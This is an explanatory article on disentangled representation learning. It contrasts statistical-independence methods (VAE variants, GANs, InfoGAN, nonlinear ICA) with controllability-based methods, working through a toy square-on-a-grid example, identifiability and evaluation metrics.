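# Disentangling by statistical independence and disentangling by controllability

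## What it means to separate the factors behind data

In disentangled representation learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to describe complicated data, such as images, with a short list of numbers, each representing one thing that varies in the world behind the data. They call these things factors of variation, which are hidden quantities that help determine what a camera or other sensor records. In portrait photographs, they include the pose of the head, the lighting and the skin tone. A description that keeps the factors separate is easier for a person to read, and many researchers have hoped that it would also make later learning tasks easier.

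Nobody observes the factors directly, so a method needs some principle for telling a description that separates them from one that mixes them. Most methods look for numbers that are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the rest. A smaller family looks for numbers that an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, can change one at a time through its actions.

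### A square on a grid

Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*, used a toy world in which an agent can push a 2×2 square up, down, left or right on a grid. In a later version, the grid is 12×12 pixels, so every image consists of 144 numbers. Two numbers, the square's horizontal position x and its vertical position y, are enough to draw any of these images. If the square can sit at any whole-pixel position, each coordinate runs from 0 to 10 and there are 121 possible images.

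*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) starts from a general picture with two steps. First, the factors take random values. Then an unknown function, called the mixing function, turns those values into an observation. In the example of the square, the mixing function $m$ maps the pair (x, y) to four painted pixels.

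A learner sees only the images. Its encoder $f$, usually a neural network, turns an image $o$ into a code $h = (h_1, \dots, h_n)$, whose coordinates are the latent variables. Many methods also have a decoder $g$, which turns a code back into an image. A code is disentangled if each latent variable depends on only one true factor, and entangled otherwise. If the true factors are x and y, the codes (x, y) and (−y, 2x) are disentangled, while (x + y, x − y) is entangled, although it contains the same information. Locatello and colleagues point out that there is no generally accepted formal definition. They work from the informal idea that a change in one factor should change one coordinate of the code.

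### Why reconstruction is not enough

The obvious way to train an encoder and a decoder without labels is to make them reproduce their input. An autoencoder is such a pair, and training minimises the reconstruction error

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert o - g(f(o)) \rVert^2$$

averaged over the images. The code normally has far fewer coordinates than the image has pixels, so the network has to compress. An autoencoder that redraws every square correctly must have stored the square's position somehow, but the error does not constrain how.

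If we attach an invertible map $T$ on codes to the end of the encoder and its inverse to the start of the decoder, the new pair computes $g \circ T^{-1} \circ T \circ f = g \circ f$, so it produces the same image and the same error for every input. For example, if $T$ sends (a, b) to (a + b, a − b), the code for a square at x = 3, y = 5 changes from (3, 5) to (8, −2). The modified decoder takes half the sum and half the difference to recover 3 and 5, then draws the square in the correct place. $T$ can also be nonlinear, and any one-to-one relabelling of the codes works, even one that scatters neighbouring positions at random. More data cannot help us choose between these codes, because they give the same error on every image.

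An experiment illustrates the algebraic result. In *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), a follow-up by Valentin Thomas, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, a plain autoencoder reconstructed the squares correctly but did not learn x and y as separate latent variables. An autoencoder trained with an extra term that rewards separate control did learn them.

### Two ways to break the tie

The statistical family adds a requirement of marginal independence. The joint distribution of the latent variables, taken over all the data, must equal the product of their separate distributions:

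$$p(h_1, \dots, h_n) = p(h_1)\,p(h_2)\cdots p(h_n).$$

The interactive family adds a requirement of controllability. Each latent variable $h_k$ must have a policy $\pi_k$, a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state, that changes $h_k$ and leaves the other latent variables (nearly) unchanged. Thomas and co-authors measure this by selectivity, the share of the total change in the code that occurs in one chosen latent variable. Checking controllability requires pairs of images from before and after an action, whereas independence can be checked with a set of still images.

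Suppose the square appears equally often in each of its 121 positions. The code (x, y) then meets both requirements, because x gives no information about y and a sideways push changes only x. The code (x + y, x − y) fails both. If x + y is 0, the square must be in the corner, where x − y is also 0, so the two variables are dependent. Each of the four pushes also changes both variables.

Other codes satisfy independence but not controllability. Let $h_1$ be the remainder when x + y is divided by 11, and let $h_2$ be y. The decoder can recover x from these, so the code loses no information. For any given y, the remainder takes all eleven values equally often, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ are exactly independent. But the code is entangled because $h_1$ depends on both positions. Independence alone cannot exclude it, and Locatello and colleagues proved that entangled codes with independent variables exist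 for any set of independent continuous factors. Controllability does exclude it, at least if the policies take a single step, because sideways pushes change only $h_1$, vertical pushes change both variables, and no push changes $h_2$ by itself.

Whether a code passes the independence test also depends on the sample. If most of the images show the square near the diagonal, x and y are correlated, and the correct code fails. Whether it passes the controllability test depends on the available actions. If the agent can also move diagonally, one of its moves raises x and y together, which changes x + y and leaves x − y alone, so the entangled code now passes. If no action can change a factor, that factor has no policy.

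### Where the contrast comes from

Bengio and colleagues introduced the idea of features paired with policies in March 2017. They compared it with other work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward, and did not set it against statistical independence. Thomas, Bengio and co-authors did so in August, in *Independently Controllable Factors*. They named three lines of work that, as they saw it, look for the factors by assuming that they are marginally independent:

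- Variational autoencoders (VAEs), whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, and whose training pulls that distribution towards a simple assumed one.
- Generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network turns random numbers into images while a second network tries to tell those images from real ones.
- Nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent source signals from an unknown nonlinear mixture of them.

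Their own plan was to "exploit the ability of a learning agent to act in the world". Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues repeated the comparison almost word for word in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (2018).

That description slightly oversimplifies nonlinear ICA. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016), which Thomas and co-authors cite, models sources that are independent of one another within each segment of a time series but whose distributions change from segment to segment. When all the segments are pooled, the sources may no longer be independent. All three lines of work use a product of separate distributions somewhere in the model, but here the sources' joint distribution is such a product only given the time segment.

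The word "independently" can also be misread as a statistical term. In "independently controllable", it means that the agent can change one factor without changing the others. Two factors can be strongly correlated in a data set and still be independently controllable.

Thomas and colleagues acknowledged that their learning algorithm was unstable, and they tested it in small grid worlds. Still, after training more than 12,000 models from the VAE family, Locatello and colleagues listed learning through interaction as a promising setting for future work.

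### What the data can determine

An added requirement is strong enough to single out the true factors if it makes them identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to reordering and a separate rescaling or reshaping of each one. This ambiguity is unavoidable because no collection of images can determine whether horizontal position should be listed before vertical position, or measured from the left edge rather than the right.

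Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, write the strictest version as an implication about a model with parameters $\theta$:

$$p_\theta(o) = p_{\theta'}(o) \;\Rightarrow\; \theta = \theta'.$$

A model is identifiable if any two parameter settings that produce the same distribution of observations are the same setting. Deep models rarely satisfy this, so Khemakhem and colleagues require only that the two settings be equivalent under some class of transformations. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the matching definition for an encoder. An encoder $f$ identifies the factors up to a given class of transformations if $f \circ m$, which applies the mixing function $m$ and then the encoder, belongs to that class.

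Three classes of allowed transformations are standard. Under permutation and rescaling, an encoder may output (−y, 2x) for factors x and y. Under element-wise reshaping, each latent variable may be any smooth invertible function of one factor, such as the cube of position. Under the affine class, the code may be any invertible linear mixture of the factors plus a constant, such as (x + y, x − y). Identifiability up to the affine class therefore doesn't guarantee disentanglement, since the factors may remain mixed.

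Identifiability is a property of a learning problem and its assumptions, rather than of a single code, as disentanglement is. Without identifiability, a training run may still produce a disentangled code by luck, but nobody could tell from the data alone. Nonlinear ICA has identifiability theorems, whereas Thomas and co-authors supported the controllability requirement with experiments.

### Scoring a code against known factors

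To test a method, researchers use data whose factors they already know, usually synthetic images. The standard set, dSprites, is a larger version of the square on a grid. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) lists its factors as scale (6 values), rotation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). The set also contains three types of shape.

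After training, the researcher runs the images through the encoder and fills in a matrix with one row for each latent variable and one column for each true factor. Each entry measures how well that variable predicts that factor. A perfectly disentangled code with one variable per factor gives a matrix with a single non-zero entry in every row and column. The common disentanglement scores differ in how they compute the entries and how they reduce the matrix to a number.

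- The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues proposed, uses the information that a latent variable carries about a factor. For each factor it takes the highest entry minus the second highest, divides by the factor's entropy, and averages.
- DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It uses importance weights from a probe, a small predictor that learns to recover the factors from the code. D is high when each latent variable matters for one factor only, C is high when each factor needs one latent variable only, and I is the accuracy of the predictions.
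- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) uses absolute correlations. It pairs each latent variable with one factor so that the correlations come out as high as possible, then averages over the pairs.

To compute the D part of DCI, let $P_i$ be row $i$ of the matrix, rescaled so that its entries sum to one. Latent variable $i$ then scores $D_i = 1 - H(P_i)$, where $H$ is the entropy with the number of factors as the base of the logarithm. A variable that matters for a single factor scores 1, and one that matters equally for all factors scores 0. The overall D is the average of these scores, weighted by each variable's importance.

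For the square, with noise-free codes, evenly spread positions and a probe flexible enough to recover the factors exactly, the scores come to:

| Code | Relation to (x, y) | MIG | D | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−y, 2x) | reordered and rescaled | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (y, (x − 5)³) | reordered, x reshaped | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| (x + y, x − y) | linear mixture | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

In the bottom row, a linear probe recovers both positions perfectly from the mixed code, so informativeness is at its maximum even though D is 0. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) uses a case like this to distinguish how much information a code contains from how that information is arranged. It also ties the scores to identifiability. If D, C and I all equal 1, and the code has as many variables as there are factors, then the code matches the factors up to reordering and reshaping, provided that zero importance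 means the probe ignores a variable. The MCC of 0.71 shows that a thoroughly mixed code can still get a score that looks good.

MCC is nonetheless the usual choice in work on identifiability. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning, a neighbouring field that looks for factors with causal meaning. Of these, 25 relied on MCC and two on DCI. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) still uses MCC to check whether a method has recovered each factor.

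Joshi and colleagues then tested the scores on codes built by formula, so that training could not affect the results. They judge MCC and D reliable when the factors are independent and each has one latent variable. Outside that case, the scores can be very misleading. A code that kept only some of the factors still had an MCC of 1, because MCC is computed only from matched pairs. A code of random noise reached 0.83 when there were half as many latent variables as samples.

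Correlated factors make the two families hard to compare because the independence and controllability requirements then diverge. As the correlation between factors grows, the MCC of a linearly mixed code rises towards 1. D errs in the opposite direction, falling close to zero even under moderate mixing, so a mixed code is hard to distinguish from one that has recovered nothing. For correlated data, Joshi and colleagues recommend $R^2$, the share of the factors' variance that a linear probe can explain. $R^2$ does stay stable, but it is 1 for both (x, y) and (x + y, x − y), so it cannot distinguish a separated code from a linearly mixed one.

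## How VAEs and GANs are trained towards independent latent variables

Reconstruction error does not distinguish between codes that carry the same information, so methods that disentangle by statistical independence have to add something to the training objective. Most of these additions date from 2013 to 2018, and much of the later work reuses or corrects them.

### The VAE objective

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, assumed that a code $h$ is drawn from a fixed distribution $p(h)$, called the prior, and that an observation $o$ is then drawn from a distribution $p(o \mid h)$, which a decoder network computes from the code. A good model gives the real images a high probability $p(o)$. But computing $p(o)$ means integrating over every possible code, which takes too much computation with a neural decoder. So alongside the decoder they trained an encoder, which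 turns an image into a distribution $q(h \mid o)$ over the codes that could have produced it.

By Bayes' rule, $p(o) = p(o \mid h)\,p(h)/p(h \mid o)$ for every $h$. If we take logarithms, add and subtract $\log q(h \mid o)$, and average over codes drawn from the encoder, we get

$$\log p(o) = \mathbb{E}_{q(h \mid o)}[\log p(o \mid h)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(h \mid o)\,\|\,p(h)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(h \mid o)\,\|\,p(h \mid o)\big).$$

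The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio between two distributions. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. We cannot compute the last divergence because it contains the true $p(h \mid o)$, but it is never negative, so the rest of the right-hand side is a lower bound on $\log p(o)$. Training a VAE maximises this bound, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The expected log-probability of the image measures reconstruction, and the divergence from the prior acts as a penalty on the code.

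In the usual version the prior is a standard normal distribution for each latent variable, with no dependence between them. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each variable, and the code is $h_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$, where $\epsilon_j$ is standard normal noise. Writing the randomness this way lets gradients flow through $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$. The penalty then has a closed form:

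$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(h \mid o)\,\|\,p(h)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\big).$$

The KL term in the VAE loss equals zero only if every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, in which case the code is independent of the image.

In a VAE, the factorised prior encourages independent latent variables only indirectly. The encoder's distribution for any single image is already a product of separate normals, but marginal independence is a property of the codes of all images pooled together.

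### Splitting the penalty into three parts

Call the pooled distribution $q(h)$. It is the average of $q(h \mid o)$ over the $N$ images in the data set. Chen and colleagues, who proposed the mutual information gap, rewrote the log-ratio inside the penalty by multiplying and dividing by $q(h)$ and by the product of its marginals:

$$\log \frac{q(h \mid o)}{p(h)} = \log \frac{q(h \mid o)}{q(h)} + \log \frac{q(h)}{\prod_j q(h_j)} + \sum_j \log \frac{q(h_j)}{p(h_j)}.$$

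The final sum requires a factorised prior. Averaging both sides over the images and their codes gives

$$\mathbb{E}_o\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(h \mid o)\,\|\,p(h))\big] = I(h; o) + \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(h)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(h_j)\Big) + \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(h_j)\,\|\,p(h_j)\big).$$

- The mutual information $I(h; o)$ measures how much a code reveals about which image produced it.
- The divergence between the joint distribution and the product of its marginals is the total correlation. It is zero exactly when the latent variables are independent.
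- The per-variable divergence measures how far each latent variable, taken alone, strays from its prior.

Total correlation also equals the sum of the variables' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and for two variables it equals their mutual information. Two jointly Gaussian latent variables with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$ each have entropy $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e)$, and their joint entropy is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big((2\pi e)^2(1-\rho^2)\big)$, so their total correlation is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$. With $\rho = 0.9$ this is $-0.5\ln(1-0.81)$, or about 0.83 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). With $\rho = 0.5$ it is about 0.14 nats, and the total correlation grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1.

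The square on the grid illustrates the three parts of the penalty. Suppose the encoder's means are x and y, standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, and every $\sigma_j$ is 0.05. The penalty then averages 3.0 nats per variable, or 6.0 in all. About 4.8 nats are information about the image, since identifying one of 121 positions takes $\ln 121 \approx 4.8$ nats. Total correlation is 0. The remaining 1.2 nats are per-variable divergence, because each variable's values form eleven narrow peaks rather than a smooth bell curve.

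If this code is rotated by 45 degrees with the same noise, its means become proportional to x + y and x − y. The reconstructions do not change, and neither does the total penalty, because rotation preserves the sum of the squared means. However, total correlation rises from 0 to about 0.9 nats, and the per-variable divergence falls from 1.2 to about 0.3. The plain VAE objective with this noise therefore has the same value for both codes, and an objective can favour the disentangled one only by weighting the parts of the penalty differently.

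### What beta-VAE loses in reconstruction

Irina Higgins and co-workers at DeepMind introduced the β-VAE, which multiplies the whole KL penalty by a factor β greater than 1. This increases the penalty on total correlation, but it also increases the penalty on $I(h; o)$, the mutual information between the code and the image, by the same factor. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, traced β-VAE's poor reconstructions to the heavier penalty on $I(h; o)$. As β increases, the code can record less about the image, and beyond some value of β it holds too little to recover the factors at all.

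For the square, raising $\sigma_j$ from 0.05 to 0.3 cuts the penalty from 6.0 to 2.5 nats. But the means for neighbouring positions are only 0.32 apart, so their codes now overlap and the decoder can only output a blurred image.

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, measured reconstruction error on dSprites. A plain VAE had an error of 0.0017 per pixel, compared with 0.0032 at β = 4 and 0.0113 at β = 60, where every generated shape looked like a blurry blob. The codes did become more separated, with the SAP score rising from 0.04 to 0.55. For each factor, this score takes the gap in predictive accuracy between the two latent variables that best predict it.

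The blur may itself contribute to the separation. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, pointed out that when codes must overlap, reconstruction error is lowest if similar images have neighbouring codes, since confusing two similar images adds little error. They trained a plain VAE and a β-VAE with β = 150 on images of a blob that varied only in x and y position. The plain VAE spread the two factors over four latent variables, and in places a small change in the code moved the blob a long way or produced two blobs. The β-VAE used two latent variables, and the blob moved smoothly along each.

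Smoothness does not explain why the latent variables line up with the factors, since a rotated code is just as smooth. Burgess and colleagues proposed that factors differ in how much they help reconstruction, so the model assigns them different amounts of capacity. Because the encoder adds noise to each latent variable separately, the model can do this only if the factors are in different variables. To test the ordering, they gave a simplified model the true factors of dSprites, allowed it to rescale each factor and add noise, and raised its total capacity from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats it encoded only x and y, with equal capacity for each. Reconstructions began to show the right scale at about 7 nats, the right shape at about 15 and the right rotation at about 24. This order supports their account of how position separates from scale, but it does not explain how x separates from y, because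 those two factors contribute equally to reconstruction.

The same experiment suggested a remedy. Instead of multiplying the penalty by β, Burgess and colleagues penalised its distance from a target capacity $C$, which they raised gradually during training so that the model could encode each new factor after learning the earlier ones. They reported disentangled codes without the earlier loss in reconstruction. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argued that a hand-made schedule is hard to control across data sets. It paired the β-VAE with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to raise the capacity automatically.

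### Penalising total correlation directly

The other remedy is to leave the information term alone. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE gives weight 1 to the information and per-variable terms and weight β to total correlation only. The difficulty is computing it. The density $q(h)$ is an average over the whole data set, while training handles a small batch of $M$ images at a time. A code drawn for one image is likely under that image's encoder distribution and very unlikely under most others, so an estimate from randomly chosen images usually misses the one that matters and comes out too low. Chen and colleagues kept the code's own image in the batch and corrected the weights:

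$$\mathbb{E}_{q(h)}[\log q(h)] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log\Big[\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{M} q\big(h^{(i)} \mid o^{(j)}\big)\Big].$$

The estimate is still biased downwards, but it needs no extra network. On dSprites and a set of synthetic 3D faces, β-TCVAE reached a higher mutual information gap than β-VAE for the same quality of density model. Removing the information penalty entirely made no significant difference, which suggests that total correlation is the part that matters. About half of the β-TCVAE runs could still score poorly, and runs with the same settings differed only in their random initialisation.

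FactorVAE (Kim and Mnih) subtracts $\gamma$ times the total correlation from the ordinary ELBO. The ELBO already penalizes total correlation with weight 1, so this objective equals that of β-TCVAE with β = 1 + γ. FactorVAE differs in estimating the total correlation with a discriminator, a network that classifies its inputs into two kinds.

1. The encoder turns a batch of images into codes, which are samples from $q(h)$.
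2. A second batch of codes has each coordinate shuffled separately across the batch. A shuffled code may take its $h_1$ from one image and its $h_2$ from another, so it is approximately a sample from $\prod_j q(h_j)$.
3. The discriminator learns to output the probability $D(h)$ that a code is unshuffled. At its best, $D(h)/(1-D(h))$ equals the ratio $q(h)/\prod_j q(h_j)$, and the average logarithm of this ratio over real codes is the total correlation.
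4. The encoder and decoder take a step that improves the ELBO and lowers the estimated total correlation.

Two images each show a square, one at the grid corner (0, 0) and the other at (10, 0). In the code (x, y), shuffling coordinates between images only produces positions on the grid. In the code (x + y, x − y), the two squares become (0, 0) and (10, 10), and shuffling can produce (0, 10), the code for a square at x = 5, y = −5. No image has this code, so a discriminator can learn to recognise it, and the resulting gradient pushes the encoder away from the rotated code.

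Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE and β-VAE on dSprites, with ten random seeds per setting. To score a model, they held one factor fixed while the others varied, found the latent variable that varied least, and measured how often this variable correctly identified the fixed factor. At nearly the same reconstruction error, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 and β-VAE about 0.73. Both learned position and scale but struggled with rotation and shape. FactorVAE's discriminator consistently underestimated total correlation, but the true value still fell during training, and fell further with larger γ. When Chen and colleagues trained FactorVAE with fully connected layers, it did worse than β-VAE on dSprites, so its advantage depends on the network architecture.

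Kim and Mnih add that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for separating independent factors. If the encoder ignores the image and always outputs the prior, total correlation is 0, but the code contains no information about the image. The penalty therefore only makes sense together with a check on reconstruction.

Kumar and colleagues' DIP-VAE (the letters stand for disentangled inferred prior) avoids both the discriminator and the density estimate. Its aim is to make the pooled distribution $q(h)$ match the prior, and it settles for matching covariances:

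$$\mathrm{ELBO} - \lambda_{od}\sum_{i \neq j}\mathrm{Cov}[\mu]_{ij}^2 - \lambda_d\sum_i\big(\mathrm{Cov}[\mu]_{ii} - 1\big)^2.$$

DIP-VAE-I uses the covariance of the encoder's means across the data set. DIP-VAE-II uses the covariance of the sampled codes, including their noise, which lets unneeded latent variables become inactive. This helps on dSprites, where there are more latent variables than factors and DIP-VAE-I tends to split one factor among several variables.

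Covariance is easy to compute, but it detects only linear dependence. In the square's rotated code, x + y and x − y have a covariance of exactly 0 but a total correlation of about 0.9 nats, so DIP-VAE's added terms cannot distinguish that code from (x, y). Kumar and colleagues also penalised third-order moments in some runs, but this doesn't help here because those moments are also 0.

The table lists the weight each objective gives to the three parts. The last column shows how many nats higher the loss is for the rotated code than for the disentangled one, if both have the same noise.

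| Method | Information | Total correlation | Per-variable divergence | Extra cost of rotated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β | 0 |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 | 0.9 (β − 1) |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 | 0.9 γ |
| DIP-VAE | 1 | 1, plus covariance terms | 1 | 0 |

Kumar and colleagues argued that their objective, unlike β-VAE's, creates no conflict between disentanglement and reconstruction. Their results on dSprites are less clear-cut. DIP-VAE-I reconstructed almost as well as the plain VAE (0.0018) but had a SAP score of only 0.19. DIP-VAE-II scored 0.53, close to β-VAE's 0.55, with a reconstruction error of 0.0079. That error is lower than β-VAE's 0.0113 but more than four times the VAE's. The evidence is stronger on photographs of celebrities, where DIP-VAE-I matched the SAP score of a β-VAE with β = 32 and had a little over half its reconstruction error.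 Locatello and colleagues later included all these variants in their comparison of more than 12,000 models, which the next section covers.

### Independent noise in a GAN

A GAN starts from independence instead of training towards it. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set the generator $G$, whose input is a random vector $z$, against the discriminator $D$, whose output is the probability that an image is real:

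$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \text{data}}[\log D(o)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited capacity, the GAN game is at its optimum exactly when the generator's images have the same distribution as the data. The designer usually draws each coordinate of the latent vector $z$ separately, so the coordinates are independent whatever the generator does with them.

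This independence is uninformative because the objective depends only on the distribution of the finished images. Suppose $z$ consists of two independent numbers $u$ and $v$, each equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10. A generator that draws the square at $x = u$, $y = v$ produces every position equally often. So does one that draws it at $x = (u - v) \bmod 11$, $y = v$, so no discriminator can tell the two apart. But in the second generator, changing $v$ moves the square both horizontally and vertically.

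A GAN also has no encoder, so by itself it can turn noise into images but can't recover the noise, or code, behind a real image. Kumar and colleagues built on VAEs instead for this reason. Others had by then added inference networks to GANs, but according to Kumar and colleagues the reconstructions were often far from the input and sometimes showed a different class of object.

### InfoGAN

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, split the generator's input into ordinary noise $z$ and a short code $c$ with independent coordinates. A plain GAN is free to ignore $c$, so they added a reward for the mutual information between $c$ and the generated image. If $P(c \mid o)$ is the true distribution of codes given a generated image, the mutual information is

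$$\begin{aligned}
I(c; G(z,c)) &= H(c) - H(c \mid G(z,c)) \\
&= H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{o}\,\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim P(c \mid o)}[\log P(c' \mid o)] \\
&= H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid o)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{c' \sim P(c \mid o)}[\log Q(c' \mid o)]\Big] \\
&\geq H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{o}\,\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim P(c \mid o)}[\log Q(c' \mid o)].
\end{aligned}$$

$H$ is entropy, and $Q$ is a network that guesses the code from the image. The inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative, and it becomes an equality when $Q$ matches $P$. One obstacle remains, since the bound still asks for samples from the unknown $P(c \mid o)$. But the code that generated an image is itself such a sample. So in practice the program draws $c$, generates an image, and scores how much probability $Q$ gives to that $c$:

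$$L_I(G, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\; o = G(z,c)}[\log Q(c \mid o)] + H(c).$$

InfoGAN subtracts $\lambda L_I$ from the GAN objective, and $G$ and $Q$ minimise the result together. $Q$ adds little computation because it shares most of its layers with the discriminator. After training, $Q$ serves as an encoder, which a plain GAN lacks, but it infers only $c$.

On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, Chen, Duan and colleagues gave $c$ one variable with ten equally likely values and two continuous variables. The ten-way variable came to represent the digit, and matching each of its values to a digit classified the images with 5% error. The continuous variables controlled the slant and width of the strokes. In a separate test with only the ten-way variable, the bound quickly reached its maximum of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats, while in an ordinary GAN the images carried little information about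 the code.

This reward ensures that the generator uses the code, but does not determine how. In the grid example with $c = (u, v)$, the generator that moves the square in both directions still lets $Q$ recover $u$ and $v$ perfectly, so it gets the full reward. Something else must have made MNIST's variables line up with slant and width, presumably the networks and the choice of one ten-way variable.

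InfoGAN rewards mutual information between code and image and β-VAE penalises it, but Kim and Mnih note that these are different quantities. β-VAE's is between real images and the codes its encoder gives them, while InfoGAN's is between codes drawn from the prior and the images its generator makes from them. When Kim and Mnih ran a more stable version of InfoGAN on dSprites, its scores were disappointingly low. It learned only scale, and training pushed its categorical variable towards encoding position. They had not searched widely over architectures, so the comparison may be unfair to InfoGAN, though they regarded sensitivity to architecture as a weakness in itself.

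### Adversarial nonlinear ICA

Brakel and Bengio (2017), in *Learning Independent Features with Adversarial Nets for Non-linear ICA*, used the adversarial game on codes rather than images, a few months before FactorVAE. Their system, Anica, has an encoder $f$, a decoder $g$ and a discriminator $D$. It does not assume a prior for the sources. One round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of observations and encode each one, $h = f(o)$.
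2. Decode the codes and measure the reconstruction error $R$.
3. Build a second batch of codes $\hat{h}$ by filling each coordinate with the value of that coordinate in a randomly chosen code from the first batch.
4. Update the discriminator to maximise $J = \log D(h) + \log(1 - D(\hat{h}))$, so that it separates real codes from resampled ones.
5. Update the encoder and decoder to minimise $J + \lambda R$.

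When the discriminator can do no better than chance, the joint distribution of the codes matches the product of its marginals. The model is also trained to reconstruct its input, to rule out the trivial solution of a code that is independent because it carries no information. Brakel and Bengio also had to normalise the codes before resampling them, since otherwise the codes could shrink to zero or grow until the discriminator failed. As an alternative to resampling, they trained a separate generator that transforms each coordinate of independent noise separately.

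They tested the system on mixtures of known signals and scored the recovered signals by the same calculation as the MCC. On linear mixtures of six synthetic signals, Anica scored 0.999, level with FastICA, a standard linear method. For post-nonlinear mixtures, in which a separate nonlinear function distorts each output of a linear mixture, it scored 0.979 on synthetic signals, compared with 0.992 for an older neural method, and 0.993 on recorded speech, compared with 0.957 for that method. For a general nonlinear mixture with 24 observed signals and six sources, it scored 0.967, compared with 0.917 for FastICA.

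Brakel and Bengio state that nothing guarantees identifiability in the general nonlinear case, and that the large number of observations only makes recovery more likely. They also had trouble choosing among trained models, because the model with the lowest loss typically didn't separate the signals best. They instead picked the settings whose loss varied least between repeated runs. For the version with the separate generator, this rule chose settings that scored 0.710 on the synthetic post-nonlinear task, although others had reached 0.980, and no one could have detected the difference without the true signals.

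### What newer work puts in their place

Papers from 2024 mostly recombined these parts. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) combined InfoGAN's $Q$ network with FactorVAE's shuffling and discriminator, and *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) kept the same total correlation penalty in a VAE with discrete codes. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) started from β-TCVAE and repeatedly decomposed the total correlation term, so that training can treat different parts of the dependence among the latent variables separately.

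*Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) minimises total correlation without a discriminator or a variational bound. For each latent variable, the method computes a table of similarities between every pair of codes in a batch and obtains the variable's entropy from the table's eigenvalues. It obtains the joint entropy in the same way, from the entry-by-entry product of the tables. The network directly minimises the total correlation, which is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy. In 90 simulated trials with noisy mixtures of three image patterns, the recovered patterns had an average similarity of 0.89 to the true ones, compared with 0.84 for the best of eleven older algorithms. All eleven were linear, so we can't infer from this result how the method compares with FactorVAE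 or Anica.

Some VAEs also change the prior. The identifiable VAE, which a later section covers, makes it depend on an auxiliary variable. *PDGMM-VAE* (Wei and Sun, 2026) replaces the shared standard normal with a separate mixture of Gaussians for each latent variable and learns the mixtures along with the networks. With a shared prior, exchanging two latent variables leaves the penalty unchanged. Different priors reduce this symmetry and allow each variable to represent a source with its own shape of distribution. Wei and Sun caution, however, that a flexible prior does not by itself imply exact recovery of the sources or full identifiability.

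## Why independence alone does not single out the true factors

VAE and GAN methods all build in or reward independent latent variables, but some entangled codes also have independent variables. For the square on the grid, one such code pairs the remainder of x + y after division by 11 with y. We can explicitly construct similar codes for any independent continuous factors.

### Rotating Gaussian factors

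Suppose two factors $a$ and $b$ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Their joint density is

$$p(a, b) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(a^2 + b^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance of the point (a, b) from the origin. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ gives new variables

$$a' = a\cos\theta - b\sin\theta, \qquad b' = a\sin\theta + b\cos\theta.$$

Rotation preserves distances and areas, so (a′, b′) has the same density as (a, b). The new variables are therefore also independent standard normals. But unless $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, each depends on both $a$ and $b$.

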